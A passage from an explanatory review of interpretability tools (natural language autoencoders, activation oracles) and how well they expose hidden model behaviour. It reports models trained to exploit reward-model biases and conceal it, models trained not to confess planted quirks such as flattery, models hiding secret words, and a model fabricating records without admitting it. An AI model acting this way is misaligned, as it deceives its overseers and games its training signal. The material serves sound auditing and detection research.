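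For most of the Taboo models, at least one explanation of the difference contained the secret word. The word was easiest to find at tokens before the user's message, so the researchers could recover it without having the fine-tuned model generate any text. They then trained two of the NLAs further, with an added reward for explanations that named the secret word. On Taboo models left out of this training, the share of explanations containing the word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

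An NLA can work on unrelated models if their activations are translated first. *One Adapter Pair per Model* converts activations from several other models into the format of Qwen2.5-7B and passes them to that model's released NLA, which stays unchanged. The cosine similarity of the reconstructions was 0.820–0.848, compared with 0.866 for Qwen's own activations. A text classifier trained on explanations of Qwen's activations was 95.3% accurate on those and 85–94% accurate on explanations of the other models' activations.

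### From verbalizer to oracle

A researcher can't ask a verbalizer about a particular property, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried turning verbalizers into activation oracles. They fine-tuned four checkpoints of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer, from different stages of its training, on LatentQA questions. For comparison, they prepared other copies of Opus 4.6 with a method that takes less compute, training them to reproduce up to 50 of the tokens preceding a given activation. This method is close to the context prediction that Karvonen and colleagues use.

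All the oracles that started from a verbalizer did better than one trained on the questions alone. However, further NLA training didn't reliably help. The warm-started verbalizer often made as good an oracle as later versions, and sometimes a better one. But on one test, the models warm-started on two or three million examples attempted to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question.

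Rephrasing a question shifted the scores of both kinds of oracle by up to 10%. The oracles also made things up confidently. The researchers found these inventions harder to spot than a verbalizer's, because a question gives an oracle a cue to build a plausible answer around. They conclude that an NLA isn't yet the most practical starting point for an oracle, and suggest mixing questions into the NLA's own training instead of adding them at the end.

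## False claims in generated explanations

An NLA can write an explanation that reconstructs an activation well but makes false claims about the text. The explanation of the carrot couplet, for example, included an invented line about a white jacket. Researchers call such claims confabulations. Claims about a model's beliefs or intentions can't be checked against a text, so how far to trust them depends partly on how often an explanation's checkable claims are true, and on why so many of them are false.

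### Themes, names and quotations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on web-style text. They then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract the checkable claims from each explanation and check them against the text. The explanation for a passage about Korean historical records included the claim that the text mentions the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the official annals of the Joseon dynasty. The passage doesn't name that source, though the guess is sensible.

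This error is typical. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and most false claims were related to the text. Zhang and Turner, who studied how NLAs depend on their warm start, report that 64% of claims about themes in this test were true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details such as quotations.

Claims that recurred across tokens were also more often true. The researchers explained the last ten tokens of each text and checked whether the claims made at the final token had appeared at earlier ones. The result supports their habit of reading for repeated themes, but repetition is weaker evidence than it looks. Neighbouring activations share much of their content and the same verbalizer describes them all, so mistakes could recur too.

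Deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. The reconstructor therefore responds to something loosely correlated with truth.

### Useful explanations made of unsupported claims

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues tested the four NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for open models. The text contradicted or didn't support 76% of the claims for both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, 83% for Gemma-3-12B and 93% for Qwen2.5-7B. These claims made up 55–75% of the words in the explanations.

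The same explanations were quite informative. A language model given only the explanation answered questions about the text's topic, sentiment, tense and nine other properties with 79–86% accuracy. It also picked the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

Both results can hold because the questions mostly don't depend on the false details. The explanation that called Jonn Hart "Kristopher Ellis" would still lead a reader to classify the text correctly as about somebody's real name. The figures for unsupported claims may also overstate how many claims are false, since a claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the activation. A model reading about Korean records might well represent the annals without having read their name. But the test leaves out predictions about upcoming text and claims about hidden computation, so mentioning a planned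 rhyme like "rabbit" would not count against an explanation.

The problem is clearer when a task requires finer distinctions. The ranking test in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* measured how well a language model could use explanations of a model's activations to pick out the true account of a conversation from close rivals. On a scale where 0% means no better than with an explanation from another conversation, it scored only 12% with explanations of Qwen2.5-7B's activations, about 25% with explanations of Gemma-3-12B's, and 92–100% with the transcript. Methods that read the Qwen explanations scored 58–74% when they only had to tell which conversation an account described.

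### Whether more training adds false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as their Claude NLAs trained. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B with the same method and found that confabulation rose with FVE (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90).

Those correlations are for a "confabulation index" that also counts bad writing:

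I(t) = ½ [ R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0) ]

Here R(t) is the share of unsupported or contradicted claims at training step t, and D(t) is the number of writing defects per explanation, such as repetition and unfinished sentences. Suppose that R rises from 72% to 80% and D from 0.6 to 1.5. The index then rises from 1 to about 1.8, and nearly all of the increase comes from writing defects. These values are made up but close to the real ones. The real share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose by at most 11 percentage points, while the number of writing defects roughly doubled or more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw the writing get steadily worse.

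A smaller disagreement remains about the claims themselves. Zhang and Turner used a different judge and found that the share of plausible claims for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. Further training therefore probably makes claims less reliable in small open models. Claude's NLAs may differ because the models are more capable, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote their warm-start texts, or because Haiku 4.5 judged claims differently. No one has run both measures on the same NLA. Neither study found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

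### A warm start made of nonsense

In another experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and Turner tested how much the warm start matters by corrupting Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking.

Their mildest change was to end every guess with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reconstruction training removed it completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. Explanations have limited length, and a sentence that never changes doesn't help the reconstructor tell activations apart. When Claude instead expressed a love of Carthage throughout its descriptions, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned the city after 200 steps. Biases that don't help reconstruction therefore tend to disappear.

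False content was much more persistent. Zhang and Turner asked Claude to replace its guesses with nonsense that was related to the text but entirely false. For a passage about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
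| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from nonsense almost caught up with the other NLA on reconstruction, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. FVE alone hardly distinguishes the two.

The exact percentages need some caution because the judge probably gave no credit to claims that mixed a correct quotation with invented context. Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly even when told to write nonsense, and the resulting NLA also gets the final token right in the example that Zhang and Turner print.

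That correct ending may explain the high FVE. An NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of Claude's guesses, which describes the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Another possible explanation is that the false statements vary with the text in a regular way. If the verbalizer always outputs "Portuguese fishing villages" for Latin American crafts, the reconstructor can learn what the phrase stands for.

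### What the reconstructor relies on

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* tests for both mechanisms. It changed each of 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA to a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. But the reconstruction clearly depends on the general subject. Paraphrasing the whole explanation preserved 89% of the reconstruction score, while blanking out its content words left 4%.

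Explanations contain false claims partly because many specifics don't seem to be in the activation. Linear probes on a single activation were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the gist. But the verbalizer learned from its warm start to write concrete sentences with names and quotations. When the activation encodes that a source is Korean and historical but not which source it is, a well-chosen guess fits this style and barely worsens the reconstruction.

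The other mechanism, a private code between the verbalizer and reconstructor, appeared in a toy model trained on simple stories, where every fact is known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The explanation said she was at a market with a mirror, yet the reconstruction was still very good. Replacing "market" or "mirror" with another wrong word made the reconstruction worse, so those particular false words were serving as signals. Private codes arose in all five standard training runs. A separately trained reconstructor used them much less. Evidence for private codes in the released NLAs is weak, so missing specifics are more likely to be the cause of most of their errors.

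### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is more fundamental than an error rate, because a good reconstruction can't show that an explanation is faithful. They define an explanation as faithful if the role it gives to an internal state is the role that state plays in producing the output. In their argument, a reconstructor only needs enough information to pick out the right activation, and a text can provide that without describing the activation's role, or while describing it wrongly. The reward depends only on how close the rebuilt vector is to the original.

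Šekrst and Geld give the example of an explanation with two parts. The first lists apologetic words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and the second says the state's purpose is to make bad news sound gentler. The reconstructor may need only the list. In that case, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not change the score. In practice the added words would probably shift the vector a little. Šekrst and Geld reply that the score would then depend on the size and direction of the shift, whether or not the words were true.

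They interpret the deletion experiment the same way. They argue that if the reconstructor tracked truth, related and unrelated false claims should be equally unhelpful. But the related ones helped more, as one would expect if helpfulness depended on closeness in activation space. The experiment also tested only claims about the text, not claims about the model's thinking.

The steering experiments are the best evidence against the idea that the words in these explanations are arbitrary tags. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations, the resulting vector made the model give more odd numbers, as one would expect from the new wording. If "reward" had been an arbitrary tag, there would have been no reason to expect its opposite to have the opposite effect. The reconstructor starts out as a language model that understands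 English, and here it evidently used the word in something like its normal sense.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words moved the vector and changed the behaviour. They object, as with other steering, that the label could still be wrong. The state could be a belief about what earns a reward, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain answers, and all three would respond to the steering in the same way. Adding the vector might also work much like adding a sentence to the prompt. The experiment would then show only that the reconstructor can write "even numbers are penalised" into an activation, not that the verbalizer read the original correctly.

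Their argument shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation. It doesn't show that claims about a model's thinking are usually false, and the steering results are a reason to think that some are at least partly right. But that evidence came from intervening on the model, not from FVE, and anyone would have to repeat the intervention for each new claim.

Šekrst and Geld propose making such interventions routine. A researcher would edit the part of an explanation that describes the state's role and rebuild the activation. If the vector didn't move, the reconstruction would not support that part. If it did, the researcher would steer the model with the difference and check whether its behaviour changed in line with the edit. Explanations would also list claims that identify the activation separately from claims about its role, and mark the untested ones as hypotheses.

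They would also report how often checkable claims are false, and treat that as the minimum error rate for uncheckable ones. This is prudent, but it assumes that uncheckable claims are false at least as often. An activation may strongly represent what the model is about to do without containing the name of a historical source, so claims about plans could be more accurate than quotations.

### Four directions

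Reconstruction also fails to reward some true information. Lek and colleagues show this with a toy case in which an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The explanation "horizontal" is true of only the first two, so it halves the number of candidates.

The reconstructor has to output a vector of length 1. Its lowest possible average squared error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the mean of the activations that fit the explanation. With no explanation, the four candidates average to (0, 0), so the error is 2. With "horizontal", the remaining candidates (1, 0) and (−1, 0) also average to (0, 0), and the error is still 2. Guessing (1, 0), for instance, gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The verbalizer earns nothing for a true and useful statement, and training has no reason to keep it.

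Lek and colleagues' solution is to give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each entry turns it into (0.55, 0.5). Given only the noisy copy, (1, 0) has a probability of 51% and (0, 1) has 44%. The best estimate is the average of all four candidates weighted by their probabilities, about (0.48, 0.41), which has a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out (0, 1) and raises the probability of (1, 0) to 96%. The estimate becomes (0.91, 0), and the squared error falls to 0.008.

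### Rewarding better estimates from noise

Flow-NLA, the method that Lek and colleagues built on this idea, replaces the usual reward with

R(h, s) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

Here h is the activation, s is the explanation, ε is the added noise, and ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of that noise from the noisy copy and s. The integral runs over λ, the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, from −8 (almost pure noise) to 8 (almost no noise). In the toy case, "horizontal" improves the average reward by about ln 2, or 0.69, the information gained by halving the candidates.

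About 96% of the differences in reward between competing explanations came from intermediate noise levels. With almost no noise, the copy reveals the activation, so every explanation looks equally good. With almost pure noise, the reward reduces to the ordinary one and is again unaffected by "horizontal".

The table shows the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support:

| Model | Released NLA | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
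|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's explanations also had 36–50% fewer writing defects than those from repeated standard training. They were about as useful for classifying texts, though for two of the three models they were slightly worse for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. This is an improvement with little loss of information, but most claims still fail. The new reward also doesn't require claims to be true, so a false phrase that reliably narrows down the candidates can still earn a high reward.

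### Paying for true claims

A more direct remedy is to reward accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing took NLAs for Qwen3-8B that had finished 500 steps of training and trained them for 50 more with an extra reward. Claude Opus 4.8 read the text up to the activation, together with four continuations sampled from the model, and scored each explanation s from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The total reward was

reconstruction reward + β (score − 5) / 4

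with β chosen so that accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in reward. Including the continuations means that an explanation can earn credit for correctly predicting what comes next, even if the text so far doesn't mention it.

This made claims about the text substantially more accurate. Most other abilities barely changed, but the NLA became worse at naming concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. This loss is worrying because an injected concept, like an unspoken suspicion or plan, is in the activations but not in the text. Bazzani and Mossing don't explain it. Plausibly, checking claims against the text trains the verbalizer to favour what the text makes likely. Lek and colleagues avoided rewards based on the source text because of a similar concern.

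The extra phase is short because a longer one leads to vaguer explanations. On a text about Cornell's Korean Language Program, the standard NLA invented links to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. An NLA trained with the accuracy reward throughout produced "academic event or presentation announcement" and "likely university setting", which is accurate but of little use to an investigator. With the short phase, the vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

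Choosing the most truthful of several finished explanations reduces false claims only slightly. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, having a judge choose from five explanations of each activation lowered the share of false claims from 74.7% to 68.8%. The paper also tested rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward went up, but mostly because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences, and an independent check found no improvement.

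### Writing out the text first

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) returns to recovering the text and makes this an explicit step. In its method, AVPO, one model writes out the text that probably produced an activation, and a separate model answers questions from that reconstruction alone. If an answer is wrong, a researcher can see whether the error was already in the reconstructed text.

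For each activation, the first model writes eight candidate texts. Each text's reward depends on how well it supports questions about the gist (35%) and details (35%), and how closely its names and numbers match the original (30%). Training then makes the better candidates more likely than the worse ones. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, four rounds of this process raised the overall score for answering questions from 0.46 to 0.61. The best existing method in the test scored 0.49.

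One test used 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text the model hadn't trained on. When asked for the patient's name, an activation oracle and two similar question-answering models invented one 87–99% of the time. AVPO invented one 10% of the time, but it gave the right name only 3% of the time, compared with 1–9% for the others. It made fewer false claims because it left names out, not because it identified them more accurately.

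The model invented names only 6% of the time before the preference training, so the new reward isn't what reduced the inventions, either. The two-step design is a more likely cause, because a model asked directly for a name tends to guess, and the second model has no name to report when the reconstructed text doesn't contain one. Preference training lowered accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, the same as answering with no information, and on age from 49% to 27%. On the main test set, the share of outputs that were mostly repetition rose from 0.6% to 28%.

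Zhao and colleagues did not compare AVPO with an NLA, so it's unclear which makes fewer false claims. AVPO's goal also limits its usefulness for audits, because an investigator usually has the text already.

### Changing the model under study

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* proposes changing the model itself so that its activations contain the facts one wants to check. The method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors during the model's training and minimises

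language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss

where the prediction loss measures how well chosen facts can be read from an activation, and w sets its weight. In the toy stories, a new NLA trained on the resulting model stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. The chosen facts were which of 64 common words had appeared recently. When a new verbalizer named one of these words, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 6% for a version of the model without RECAP. Separately trained linear probes did much better than the verbalizer, ranking its true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.965. RECAP raised the model's language-modelling loss by about 0.01, which is within the noise.

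Probes were also harder to fool than the reconstruction score. In one test, an attacker replaced a true word in an explanation with the false word that kept the score highest. This avoided about 87% of the drop in score that a random false word causes, so the score was nearly useless for detecting the replacement. The probe still separated true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.952. On the model without RECAP, a probe did no better than chance.

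RECAP shares the main limitation of linear probes, that someone must choose the facts in advance. It gave no advantage for words outside the chosen 64. Adding it to a finished model requires further training, and most of its benefit disappeared within 250 steps of ordinary training once the researchers removed the predictors. Applying the prediction loss at every tenth step preserved much of the benefit. The method also shows only what an activation stores. Replacing the activations that held the chosen words barely changed the model's behaviour, so an explanation could name those words correctly without explaining why the model acted as it did.

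## Whether the tools help investigators find and predict behaviour

To measure how much a tool helps investigators, researchers give them the same task with and without it and compare the results. They measure this separately from accuracy because an explanation that gets names and quotations wrong can still lead an investigator to the cause of a strange behaviour, and an accurate one may add nothing to what the conversation already shows. The investigators are usually language-model agents, because a reliable comparison takes many runs. So far, some tools have helped agents discover what researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but they haven't helped agents predict how ordinary models respond to a changed prompt.

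### A model that exploits its grader

The most encouraging result for NLAs comes from an auditing game, in which investigators must find a behaviour trained into a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The first of its two training stages included synthetic documents about a fictional University of Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

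The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the original publication on this game. Depending on the run, it could talk to the model, search the model's training data, look up SAE features or read NLA explanations. It had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour and list as many quirks as it could. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. To win, the auditor had to establish in its report that the model had learned that its habits were documented reward-model biases, not just point out the chocolate.

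The researchers adapted the grading rules from an earlier version of the game and added credit for evidence from the model's internals. They adjusted the rules using 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, then kept the rules fixed for all runs. The added credit is reasonable, but it mostly benefits agents that can read internals.

Anthropic reports that auditing agents without training data won 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for something like a recipe, noticed chocolate in the response and ran the NLA on that response. Some of the NLA's explanations, most often those at the token that opens the assistant's turn, described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases".

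SAEs didn't reliably help. Both the SAE and the NLA were trained on generic text that never mentioned the Oxford study. This SAE had no feature for reward-model bias, just as the other dictionaries had no refusal feature, although it did have features for individual biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes. In the earlier version of the game, an SAE did help when its training text included the documents about the study. The NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training drew this knowledge out.

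The verbalizer might then have recalled the study from its own weights instead of reading it in the activation, much as activation oracles could describe censored topics without being given an activation. An NLA for a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through didn't, though they often mentioned individual biases. This difference suggests that the activations did contribute, but it also makes the choice of layer a practical problem. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had found a feature for reward-model bias there, and an investigator of an unfamiliar model would have no such guide.

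NLAs also raised the win rate when the agent could search all the training data. They didn't help when it could search only the first-stage data, because the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents with all the data did worse than agents with only the first-stage data. They seemed to assume the problem came from the later training and mostly searched there.

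NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of quirks the agent found. Finding a quirk depends mostly on choosing good prompts, because the right question makes it visible in the model's output. NLAs mainly helped connect the quirks to their common cause.

### Other planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and was further trained not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

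With only a chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised the success rate to between 52% and 58% by using another language model to generate many varied prompts, such as openings of texts for the model under investigation to continue. None of the three read activations. The logit lens and SAEs helped little on any type of model. Activation oracles did somewhat better and beat the chat interface on eight of the 14 behaviours.

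The results depended heavily on whether the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it or from example conversations. On the document-trained models with the weaker form of training against confession, the five tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made almost no difference on the conversation-trained models. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis.

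The effect of training is clearer in a study of "model organisms", models that researchers train to have an unusual behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained harmless quirks into 61 small models, such as mentioning submarines in any military context. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens all revealed a quirk much more easily after some training methods than after others.

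A tool's success in an auditing game depends partly on how the researchers built the target model. Researchers usually plant a quirk by training it into a finished model. When Szablewski and colleagues instead mixed the quirk into one of the model's normal training stages, it was often harder to find. It was generally much harder to find in models that had learned it from another model's outputs. These models have only about a billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in larger models.

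### Predicting the effect of an edit

CHIVE (Karvonen et al., August 2026) tests tools on behaviours that nobody planted. Most of its starting prompts are real conversations between users and chatbots. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times, and an agent looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses. The agent then edits the prompt, collects another 30 responses after each edit and measures how much the behaviour changes.

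In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly treated "max" as the upper limit in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30, so the names apparently affected its explanations more than the arithmetic did. With the original names and a comment explaining what the parameters did, Gemma still made the mistake 73% of the time.

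Each experiment becomes a claim that an edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because they come from hypotheses the agent considered worth testing.

A second agent, the predictor, reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some runs it can also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times, but it can't run the edit. The table shows the AUC for three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B:

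| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The results were similar for Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning.

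The explanations almost never included an explicit statement that the feature changed by the edit caused the behaviour. The researchers found one for three of the 479 true claims they checked (0.6%), and for only 1.2% when they searched the explanations of every token in the conversation. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated information already available to the predictor in the conversation. Adding these clues to its predictions raised the AUC by 0.001.

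The tools did change the predictor's answers, usually towards predicting that the edit wouldn't matter. With the NLA, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

In one example, explanations helped a predictor judge a claim about Gemma, which had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its answer if the prompt said the chatbot must reply in natural language. None of the explanations mentioned MiniLM's limitation, so the predictor inferred that the added requirement would make no difference. It lowered the probability it gave the claim from 50% to 25%, and the claim was false.

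In another case, the explanations were misleading. Gemma had to look up the goals that video streamers set, but the user hadn't named a channel. It entered "xqc", a famous streamer's name, which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing that default eliminated the behaviour. The predictor had predicted that the change wouldn't matter, because the explanations mentioned famous streamers.

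Predicting the result of an edit has little practical value in itself, because anyone with access to the model can run the experiment. A complete CHIVE investigation costs about $2, not counting the compute for the model under study. The test is a proxy for questions that researchers can't check by running an edit, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. Failure to predict the results of edits suggests that a tool would also fail on these harder questions, though the two kinds of question may differ.

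### Hidden knowledge, hints and invented records

Bazzani and Mossing designed three tasks that resemble audit questions, all using Qwen3-8B. The first is the test of hidden knowledge described earlier, in which Qwen could identify a writer's age group, period or native language better from the explanations than from the text. They used 901 blog posts, 996 book excerpts and 849 essays by speakers of nine languages, and removed any text that gave away the answer.

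The second task is closer to CHIVE and involves wrong answers from Qwen that a misplaced black square may have caused. The test set contains 438 cases in which the square caused the mistake and 438 in which Qwen made the same mistake without it. A language model reads the NLA's explanation at the final square and estimates which kind of case it is. Scores improved over the first 100 training steps and then levelled off.

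The third task uses cases in which a tool is broken and Qwen invents a record, citation or status without admitting it. The researchers had a language model rate from 0 to 10 how clearly each explanation indicated that the information was made up, and counted scores of 7 or more. Only about 1% of explanations from honest conversations scored that high, so a high score is evidence that Qwen made something up. But the results varied too much between training runs to show which NLA was best.

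With longer training, the explanations got worse at dating books and naming methods for maths problems, but they kept getting better at revealing secret words and injected concepts for most of the 500 steps.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the pressure to reconstruct may have caused the declines, and that the NLA may need more training to find secret words. The activations may contain little information about the hints. These explanations fit the scores, but the researchers didn't test them directly.

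### Mathematics without written working

In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) tested whether NLAs can reveal reasoning that a model does without writing it down. They gave three open models about 900 competition maths problems and asked for immediate answers. They applied the NLA to the activation at the last token before the answer.

One of the best explanations came from Gemma-3-27B when it had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The explanation included the formula (y2 − y1)/(x2 − x1), the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with some wrong numbers. Explanations this good were rare. Gemma answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly. For 76% of those 45, the explanation at least hinted at reasoning that could have led to the answer, but for only 16% did it resemble a chain of thought. Of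 the 78 explanations before wrong answers, 14% contained such hints and only one resembled a chain of thought. The results for Llama-3.3-70B were similar.

A convincing explanation might be a guess, because a verbalizer that can recover the problem and predict the answer could invent the steps between them. Inventing those steps would also be easier when the answer is right. Hu and Greenblatt had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write fake explanations from the problem statements alone. The best of ten fakes reconstructed the activation as well as the real explanation did, though a single fake usually didn't.

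The NLAs also reconstructed small differences between activations poorly. When the researchers varied only the price of a can of soup in one problem, all three NLAs had an FVE below 0, meaning that always guessing the average activation would have been more accurate. Gemma's NLA still picked up some of the difference between prices, but Qwen2.5-7B's apparently picked up none.

Steering tests were inconclusive. One problem asks for the smallest positive whole number n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The right answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The explanation suggested that Gemma was looking for the smallest Carmichael number, a special kind of composite number, which is 561. When the researchers corrected this in the explanation and steered Gemma with the resulting difference vector, it answered 6. But in a wider test, the corresponding vector from a different problem also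 produced the right answer about 17% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the mistake without the explanation. Hu and Greenblatt conclude that these NLAs may reveal unwritten reasoning, but not reliably.

### What could reconcile the results

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes getting clear gains for agents as an open challenge, citing CHIVE. NLAs did help in the auditing game, so the question is how that task differs from those without clear gains.

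Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours stand out. For example, if a model has learned to keep a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active at the start of the model's reply but appears nowhere in the conversation. A natural behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, that doesn't stand out from the rest of the text. Experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues and by Szablewski and colleagues confirm that how researchers plant a behaviour affects how well tools find it, but they don't test whether this explains the negative result on CHIVE.

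The tasks also require different information. To win the auditing game, an agent has to learn that the model associates its habits with reward-model bias, which a single activation can reveal. In CHIVE, it has to work out how the output would change if the prompt were different. Current NLAs make few causal statements, so they seldom provide this information directly, but the activations might still contain it.

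Activations may sometimes contain information that the oracle misses. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post about the tests described earlier, reports that a linear probe scored an AUC of 0.77 at detecting whether a model had changed its answer to please the user, compared with 0.60 for the oracle. However, the researchers tested the probe on its own training examples, so it may have memorised them.

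The tools could also have failed on CHIVE because the predictor didn't need help. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with written reasoning by keeping only the claims to which the predictor had given a probability between 25% and 75%. The AUC from the conversation alone fell from 0.87 to 0.78, but the tools still didn't help. Poor use of the tools could also explain the failure, as it was a problem in *AuditBench*. The researchers tried different prompts, more tool calls and more tokens per call, and had Claude Fable 5 optimise the set-up overnight. None of this produced a gain, so poor use is an unlikely explanation, although a very different way of using the tools might work.

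Nobody has tested whether better NLAs would change the result. The auditing game used an NLA that Anthropic trained for its own model, while CHIVE used public NLAs for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B. Hu and Greenblatt's results suggest that the public Gemma NLA misses a lot of detail. It also reads a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth at which the Haiku NLAs missed the root cause. But weak NLAs wouldn't explain why SAEs and activation oracles also failed on CHIVE.

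Supporters of NLAs often argue that they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which investigators can then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with four case studies from the original NLA paper, including the carrot couplet and a model that answered an English prompt in Russian. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for five possible causes. With both models, in each of the four cases, the cause found with the NLA was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

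This is a small test, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions. The models might also have memorised the couplet, which Lindsey and colleagues discussed in 2025. Still, the result suggests that investigators often need more help choosing between possible causes than thinking of them. An NLA could be more useful for scanning many conversations when nobody yet knows which behaviour needs explaining.

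### Training models to predict themselves

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own conversations and trained them to say whether a given edit would change their behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples from investigations by Claude Opus 4.6, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 examples from its own investigations.

Both models improved substantially on new conversations, including simulated safety tests unlike the training data. Their AUCs were within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's when it read the same conversations. The training also helped them judge whether a hint or a user's opinion had changed their answer, which they weren't trained to do. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes to almost all of these questions. Afterwards, it correctly identified 82% of the cases in which a user's opinion had changed its answer to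 a moral question, with a false-alarm rate of 9%.

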